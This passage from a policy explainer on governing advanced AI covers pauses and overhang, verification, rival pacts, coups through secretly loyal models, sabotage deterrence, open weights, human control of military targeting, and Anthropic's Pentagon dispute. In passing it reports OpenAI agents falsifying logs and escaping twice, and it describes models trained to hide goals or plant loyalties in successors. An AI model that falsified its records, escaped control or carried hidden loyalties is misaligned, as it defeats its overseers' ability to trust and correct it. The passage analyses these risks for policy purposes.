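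In the US National Project scenario, the government races to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher call this extremely dangerous because it depends on too many things going right, including keeping a lead, avoiding war and controlling a rapidly self-improving system. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, rival powers keep progress slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. This works only while each can see what the others are doing and can act in time, and an attack could escalate.

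The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison probably favours their preferred plan. The "low" ratings for the Halt seem to describe one that works, while the "high" ratings for the National Project include many ways it could fail. A fairer comparison would include the chance that a Halt collapses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% with no Halt, 5% under a Halt that holds, and 40% if one collapses after a few years and a hurried race follows. If a Halt has a probability *q* of holding, trying one lowers the risk when

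$$5\%\,q + 40\%\,(1-q) < 30\%$$

which means that *q* must be more than about 29%. So even a Halt that will probably fail could be worth trying, provided that failure doesn't leave people much worse off than before. Overhang is one reason that it might.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or ideas that could make progress jump when a pause ends. Anthropic gives the example of a ninefold improvement in a normal year, with computing power and algorithms each contributing a factor of three. Suppose governments stop the training of larger models for two years and then lift the ban completely. The table shows the size of the largest model at the end of each year, starting from 1.

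| End of year | No pause | Training stops | Training and chip supply stop | Training, chip supply and research stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pause) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (pause) | 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (after the pause) | 729 | 729 | 81 | 9 |

If a two-year pause stops only training, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. Developers can then make three years' progress in the year after the pause and catch up to where they would have been without it. Safety researchers gain two years to study the old models, but the next ones arrive much more suddenly. Stopping the supply of chips and the research as well prevents this jump.

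The second column is close to a worst case. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and a developer may need to build the intermediate models to learn how to build the largest. But AI systems that do research could make the stock of ideas grow faster than in the table.

Evidence from other technologies is mixed. The world land speed record rose from 204 miles per hour in 1927 to 394 in 1947, then barely moved for 16 years. Meanwhile, aircraft makers greatly improved the jet engine. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record jumped from 407 miles per hour in 1963 to 601 in 1965, slightly above the old trend.

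Tall buildings did not catch up in this way. The world's tallest building was 241 metres high in 1913 and 381 metres in 1931, when the Empire State Building opened. That record stood until 1970, when the World Trade Center reached 417 metres. If heights had kept rising at the earlier rate, the record would have been more than 680 metres by then.

Car racing may have differed because technology from outside the sport kept getting better and was easy to adopt. AI is more like car racing in this respect, because its chips have other uses and keep improving. AI has probably had an overhang before. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition system, beat its rivals by a wide margin after training on just two graphics cards made for video games. Developers then increased the computing power used in their largest training runs much faster than chips improved. None of these gaps came from a ban, so they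 are only rough guides to what would happen after one.

Governments could reduce an overhang by limiting chip production during the pause, or by ending the pause gradually. A rule limiting growth to ninefold per year after the pause would remove the jump in the table's second column. Slowing development largely avoids this problem, since developers keep using new chips as they arrive.

### Losing the lead

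If careful developers slow down and others don't, the others catch up. A developer with a six-month lead can pause for six months or run at half speed for a year. Either way it gains six months for safety work before its rival draws level. A developer that slows down alone can therefore gain no more time than its lead, unless its slowdown also slows the rival.

Slowing development may well lower the risk. Followers often copy the leader's methods or train on its models' answers, so they have less to copy when the leader slows down. Amodei wants to lengthen the US lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips while negotiating with China. These aims conflict to some extent. The controls give the United States time it could spend on safety, but they may also lead China to see a US proposal to slow down as a way to keep it behind.

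A mutual slowdown avoids most of this loss. According to ABC News, Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each side's deterrent. But the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers, not warheads, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. AI developers could similarly get around a cap on computing power by putting more effort into efficient algorithms.

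### What inspectors would have to check

Chips are the easiest thing to monitor. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, needs about 29,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 to finish in 100 days. (This assumes each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.) The chips would use around 40 megawatts, about as much power as 30,000 American homes. A developer breaking the rules with only 1,000 chips would need about eight years to finish the same run.

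Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes nearly all the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, so governments could count new chips fairly well. Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

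Satellites can spot a large data centre from its buildings and cooling equipment, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. A government that banned larger training runs would still let companies use models to answer customers' questions, often on the same chips. The two activities are increasingly hard to tell apart, because much of today's training involves having a model attempt problems and rewarding its good attempts. An inspector could learn more from the computers' activity logs, but companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. The logs may also be unreliable, since OpenAI's agents have falsified theirs.

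Amodei considers embedded evaluators key to verifying any promise about pace. They can see more than a satellite can, but even they would struggle to enforce a speed limit. For example, METR could only narrow Anthropic's speed-up to a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company limited to 1.5 times could far exceed its limit, and no one could prove it. A limit on the size of a training run is easier to check, though size is a weaker indicator of how dangerous the model is.

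Inspectors could probably detect a large, fast training run today, at least in a country that let them in, but they could not reliably detect a small or slow one. Barnett and Scher treat much of this problem as unsolved. Their research agenda lists about 400 questions, including how to monitor known computing power during a Halt and how to control AI by means other than chips.

### A pact between rivals that don't trust each other

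An agreement to slow AI development may not need perfect verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries don't need shared values to reach one, because neither gains from an AI system that copies itself, evades control or helps terrorists build a biological weapon. Wagman considers it unrealistic to negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development, and proposes that the countries instead agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in the use of chips. If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or stop specified work before the ability arrived.

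Each country would still be tempted to cheat. For Wagman, the aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and costly enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice. Suppose that a country gains *G* if it cheats and gets away with it, loses *C* if it is caught, and has a probability *d* of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay when

$$d > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

If the loss from being caught is as large as the gain from cheating undetected, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. If the loss is three times the gain, they only need to catch more than a quarter.

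The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that works against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere are then suspicious of transactions involving those countries. Countries often change their laws to get off the list, even though the task force cannot fine them. An AI pact could use access to chips or markets to put similar pressure on countries.

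The argument is weakest for the most powerful AI. A money launderer who escapes detection gets rich, but a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage. The gain from cheating, *G*, would then be enormous, and no penalty would matter if the cheat were already too powerful to punish. Detection therefore has to come early, which is a good reason to use warning signs that appear well before the dangerous ability does. Both governments would also be much less tempted to build superintelligence if they believed it would escape their control. A pact of this kind depends at least as much on that shared belief as on inspectors.

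### Who controls the halt

An institution that can shut down any data centre in the world could abuse that power. It might ignore its own members' secret projects, giving those members a monopoly, or threaten to cut off the AI on which another country's economy depends. Barnett and Scher admit that an Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends, and hope to limit the danger by designing it carefully and sharing enforcement among many countries. Requiring several rival governments to agree before a shutdown would make it harder for one of them to misuse the power, but would also let any of them protect its own project by refusing.

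A longer halt also needs more intrusive enforcement. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after four years the training run that took 29,000 chips would take about 360, few enough to fit in one room. Inspectors would have to search far more places, or governments would have to restrict AI research and what scientists publish about it. A one-year pause needs much less intrusive enforcement, because only a few companies could train a frontier model in that time, and most governments already know where their data centres are.

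## Is it safer for one project or many to build the most advanced AI?

Unless governments halt frontier AI development, somebody will build the next generation. Today several American and Chinese companies are competing to do so. The US government could merge the American efforts into a single national project like the Manhattan Project, and a congressional commission has called for one. Or governments could let development spread, even to the point where anyone can download the most capable models.

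Merging American companies' AI projects into one would end the race between the companies and might make their models harder to steal, but it would give a few people great power and could alarm China. Spreading development across many projects makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but it gives better tools to criminals as well as defenders.

### Merging the Western projects

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compares one project with many in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), looking mainly at racing, theft and the concentration of power.

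Merging Western companies' AI efforts into one project would remove most of the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit is smaller if laws could restrain that race anyway. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

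Merging the West's AI projects into one could either help or hurt the West in its race with China. With pooled computing power, the project might move faster and build a longer lead, which it could later use to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also slow the project. And a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

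A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to break into, and it could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably attack it sooner and harder. Forethought therefore expects merging projects to do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China. The government could get some of the same benefit by providing strong security to several companies or requiring them to have it.

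The number of projects also affects the chance of an accident. If each of *n* projects independently has a probability *a* of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

If each project's risk, *a*, is 2% (an invented figure), the total risk is 2% for one project and about 10% for five. If racing doubled *a* to 4%, the risk from five projects would be about 18%. If good regulation cut *a* to 0.5%, it would be about 2.5%, slightly more than the original 2% for one project. The formula assumes that projects are independent, but companies that use similar methods tend to make similar mistakes, so extra projects add less risk than it implies.

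Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It lists several things that could change its mind, including evidence that governments can't secure several projects or can't regulate the race between them. The conclusion also depends on how dangerous misalignment is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do. Someone as worried about loss of control as Kokotajlo could accept most of this analysis and still want a merger.

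Rising training costs suggest that fewer projects will build advanced AI, but not necessarily only one. Some people support a merger because they think one will happen anyway, as training becomes too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought doubts this, because if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

Governments could also build advanced AI together. Forethought explores this option in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) and offers a plain-English draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, though it describes both as work in progress. If China joined, a joint project could avoid the race that an American merger might intensify. But it might leave no comparable outside project to check its work, so how its members divided control would matter even more.

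### How AI could help a small group seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state. Many may refuse an illegal order, which makes coups difficult, especially in established democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways that AI more capable than human experts could remove this protection.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey one person. This could begin without a plot. For example, an army in a hurry might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which should take priority when they conflict.

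A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation would do the same to its successor, and so on until the armed forces bought a compromised system. Finally, a few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy to themselves. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces didn't intervene.

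If a single project built the most advanced AI, no outside developer would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the project could not trust its own AI to do the checking. With several projects of similar ability, a government could use one company's AI to monitor another's. Competition also gives companies a commercial reason to sell their best models, which a monopoly can keep for itself. If the armed forces bought all their AI from one supplier, a single hidden flaw could affect every AI system they had.

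All of this is speculative. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, but when Forethought wrote in April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover. The mechanism has since become more plausible. Anthropic met its threshold for AI-accelerated research in November 2026, and as AI systems do more of the work to build their successors, fewer employees are able to notice tampering.

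Having many projects doesn't remove the danger. If one company pulls far ahead, its leaders have exclusive access to the most advanced AI, much as the leaders of a national project would. Forethought accepts that merging projects could reduce other risks, but recommends against it unless those risks make it necessary.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A national project could also frighten other countries into attacking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can use this fear to restrain one another. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it.

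The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals. They would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded, perhaps starting by secretly spoiling training runs and eventually bombing data centres, which are too large and hot to hide easily. A state that expected this would not try to dominate.

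Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible and could start a war. Mazarr argues that neither the US nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small advances. The result could be what Mazarr and two colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first.

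AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes an older plan, with the same weakness, to enforce an AI treaty by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike if necessary.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. If spies noticed this 80% of the time when it was true, and raised a false alarm 10% of the time when it wasn't, about 70% of their alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but the problem is probably real, since even METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could estimate the company's acceleration only roughly, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less.

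In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states will spy on each other's projects and prepare to sabotage them whether or not anybody recommends it. MAIM would add rules to make this less volatile, including agreed inspections and a series of escalating responses that starts with mild ones. They also propose a warning line, which a state would cross if it let AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, which would leave time to react.

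Critics such as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage can deter as nuclear weapons do. One objection is that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because sabotage is meant to stop a project, not to punish an earlier attack. RAND researchers object that a state may as well try to finish its project, since it loses the project whether it gives up or a rival destroys it. This objection is less convincing if the rival begins with small acts of sabotage, which slow the project, raise its cost and leave time for talks.

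The two sides disagree most sharply over whether states should protect their data centres. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden them, and to pledge not to attack China's. If neither country can destroy the other's AI, neither has much reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to remain vulnerable, and think that a state which heavily fortified its project would look as if it were preparing to dominate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a position close to Mazarr's. It recommends making the AI industry resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying either to win the race or to slow it.

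Whether states should threaten to sabotage rival AI projects depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, no single moment justifies an attack and resilience is the better policy. A sudden leap would give rivals a stronger motive to strike. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it harder to rely on a slow transition, but it doesn't make threatening sabotage safer. Inspections and agreed warning signs would reduce the danger in either case, and states could adopt them without threatening to attack each other.

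### Resilience instead of restricted access

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety requires restricting advanced AI to a few organisations. They use the term nonproliferation for policies that aim to do this, such as licences to build powerful models, bans on open weights and export controls on chips. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm when something goes wrong, wherever it starts.

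Critics of nonproliferation, which would limit advanced AI to a few developers, argue that it can't last because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that it makes society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if governments rely on secrecy, they may have no other defence ready when someone steals a model.

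A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were expensive but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, and estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They propose using those months to protect hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies. To guard against biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

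Kapoor and Narayanan give software security as a precedent. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. They concede that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that AI may bring another.

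Restricting access and building resilience can work together, since a delay gives defenders time to prepare. But resilience requires thousands of organisations to act, many of them short of money and staff, and the slow patching after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows how this weakens the case for it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have so far done little to build resilience, partly because it is easier to put the burden on a few AI companies.

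Narayanan and Kapoor's position is weakest on misalignment. In 2025 they imagined a robot that steals paperclips because somebody told it to fetch them quickly, and predicted that its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did pause training when its agents escaped again in September, but the second escape suggests that its fixes after the Hugging Face attack weren't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend spreading AI cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't change course on models that people have already downloaded.

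### Moonshot's open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Releasing a model's weights spreads AI further than selling access to it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, open weights can keep power from concentrating, but they make it harder to stop malicious users and enforce rules.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce this danger before releasing its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

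The new model would have gained 57.5 points over K3, but the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model is somewhat worse at hacking than it might have been, but still far better than the one Moonshot had released a few months earlier. This improvement is probably hard to avoid, because hacking requires many of the same skills as programming.

The removal may still have targeted the right skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot tried to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits, the skill that matters most to attackers. Maier also notes that outsiders could not check the company's figures before it released the weights. They can now test the released model, but not the 90.5% version, which Moonshot has not released.

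ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is weak because it compares Kimi with the best model in the world, regardless of who can use that model. Anyone who downloads Kimi can run it without filters or monitoring, which is not possible with Anthropic's restricted models. Kimi could therefore help criminals who had no access to a stronger model. The standard also allows more dangerous releases each time another company advances the frontier.

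By 4 November, anyone could download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. That is too much for an ordinary home computer, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent machines large enough to run it.

Moonshot can't take back those copies. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability next year, the company can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch to it. Users with their own hacking data could also train the model to recover some of what Moonshot removed. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in June. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Even if the final rules cover models like Kimi, they will come too late to keep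 this one in China.

The release has benefits. As Moonshot argues, more organisations can now inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital could inspect its code without sending it to an AI company, and no foreign government could cut off its access. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome the open release but not the removal, since they say that removing skills with both good and bad uses weakens resilience.

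Removing the material probably made the release safer than publishing the full-strength model would have been. It is much less clear whether publishing the weights was safer than keeping them private. The test measures what the model can do, not whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it. Moonshot could have waited to find out, but that would have delayed the benefits.

### Safeguards for one project or several

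In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought argues that the number of projects matters less than how well either arrangement is designed. A national project could train and test the most powerful models, then let private companies adapt and sell slightly weaker ones. If there are several projects, they could be required to get a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable model. Both designs split power that one organisation would otherwise hold, but they depend on a competent government.

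The same principle applies inside a project. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI for a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or large operations could need approval from several officials. The armed forces should also buy from more than one supplier, and those suppliers should not all use the same company's AI to design their systems.

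Sharing AI capabilities widely makes a coup harder but can help terrorists. Forethought therefore recommends different access for different skills:

| What the AI can do | Who should have access or oversight |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public, where possible |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, under monitoring, and others later |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and outside auditors |
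| Weapons research | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies |

Outside auditors should look for secret loyalties, which ordinary tests may miss. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. METR had much less access when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. A developer can also record a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store it in several places, so that others can detect later tampering, though this won't reveal a loyalty inserted during training.

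Developers can also train models to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup or insert secret loyalties into other models. This would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide now. It is hard to do well because the law may be unclear in the crisis where it matters most, when a president and a court both claim authority. A model also has to defer enough to be useful as a soldier, but not so readily that it could easily be used for a coup. Forethought suggests that several independent groups test models in many crises like this before any army relies on them.

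A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, including the model's training to refuse. Contracts and shared control would be harder to remove, because a government can't change its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and officials who share control of a system have a reason to resist losing it. If a model's weights are open, users can train it to stop refusing, so protection has to come from many other people having the same model and from limits on who can get weapons.

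## How do rules on the use of AI change the risk?

An AI system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be dangerous if people let it make decisions that are too important to delegate, or too fast or numerous for anyone to check. Rules on use might prevent this kind of harm by reserving some decisions for people, while better security and training don't prevent it.

Software much simpler than AI has already caused harm in this way. From 2015 the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, appeared to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand. Without that check, the government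 sent about 20,000 letters a week and left the recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Although the software worked as designed, the government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

### What human control requires

Governments often promise to keep a "human in the loop", which may mean only that somebody presses a button. Human control lowers the risk if the person has:

- time to think before the decision takes effect;
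- information that doesn't all come from the system they are checking;
- authority to refuse, without risking their career by slowing things down;
- responsibility afterwards, so that someone investigates mistakes and answers for them.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little other information.

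The number of decisions matters as much as their speed. An officer who spends ten minutes on each recommended target can review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 recommendations a day would need 21 officers. Five officers would have less than two and a half minutes for each target. If a law requires human approval but doesn't limit the number of recommendations or set a minimum number of reviewers, an army can comply by approving targets faster.

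### How readily people defer to automated advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may trust the machine too much, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that usually warned them when something needed attention, and others had only the instruments. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students using it complied about 65% of the time, even though the instruction contradicted instruments they knew were reliable.

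*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to war. Participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies and civilians. They then identified one image without its symbol and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Because the robot disagreed at random, following it would, on average, make anyone who was right more than half the time less accurate.

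Knowing a little about AI may not help people judge when to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more without improving their judgment, though the survey compared different people and so can't establish how training would change any one of them.

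These experiments don't show how often soldiers defer to AI in a real war, because most participants were civilians and nobody died if they were wrong. Trained officers may check more carefully because they know a mistake could kill a family, or less carefully if they are exhausted and a commander is waiting. But the results are a good reason not to count human approval as a safeguard until somebody has tested how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

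### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone video. The current system, which Palantir supplies, combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

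On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission put the toll at 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

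AI's role is much less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting, but its headline goes too far, since the officials named AI as one cause among several. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

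Petraeus may well be right, but people do not necessarily have control just because they make the decision. If the reports are accurate, the people who approved the strike had outdated information and many other targets to consider. The cuts had also affected the office responsible for protecting civilians, whose staff might have objected. Accountability since the strike has also been weak, because the inquiry remains secret.

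A human analyst with the same old images might have chosen the same building. AI may have contributed mainly by making it possible to choose so many targets so quickly, which left less time to notice that one of them was a school. Better image recognition would do little to fix the problem of outdated images, but a rule requiring a recent image of every target might have prevented the strike, whether or not anyone used AI.

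In response, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could help if the second system uses different data from the first, for instance by searching for signs that a site has changed since the last photograph. If both systems use the same old database, the second will probably repeat the first one's mistake and make the officer more confident in it.

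Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can protect civilians by making strikes more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced the AI system Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. The rise doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm, because President Trump loosened the limits on strikes in parts of Somalia at about the same time, in March 2017.

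### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to an army can try to limit its use by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts allowed the agencies to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. An AI system could read everybody's messages with a far smaller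 staff, so a practical limit that once protected people would disappear without any change in the law.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government. He also warned that he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to comply. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two different laws.

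The courts have reached opposite results under those laws:

| Court | Date | Result | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, San Francisco | 27 August 2026 | For Anthropic | The government unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism |
| Federal appeals court, Washington | 25 September 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1 | A broader law covers a supplier that can alter how its product works, whatever its motives |

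In the San Francisco case, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but its majority held that the relevant law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has no hidden switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Reuters'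 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

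The government's side has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a military can't plan around a supplier it depends on if that supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But an "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does, and no federal law forbids autonomous weapons as such. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law, which would bind every supplier and leave no company with a veto.

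Anthropic's restrictions probably did less to limit military AI than the size of the dispute suggests. According to Judge Lin's order, the company couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

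The greater effect may be on those other suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's interpretation stands, a supplier that finds its model unreliable for some military purpose has a strong reason not to restrict that use in its contract.

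### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armies want such weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and partly because some defences must react faster than a person can. Supporters add that a machine doesn't panic or take revenge. But one software fault can affect every copy of a weapon, and two opposing systems could escalate a clash before either side's commanders understood it.

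A treaty could limit autonomous weapons without requiring a person to approve every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limit the others by type of target, area and length of operation. This would still allow an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles, but would ban a swarm that hunts people through a city.

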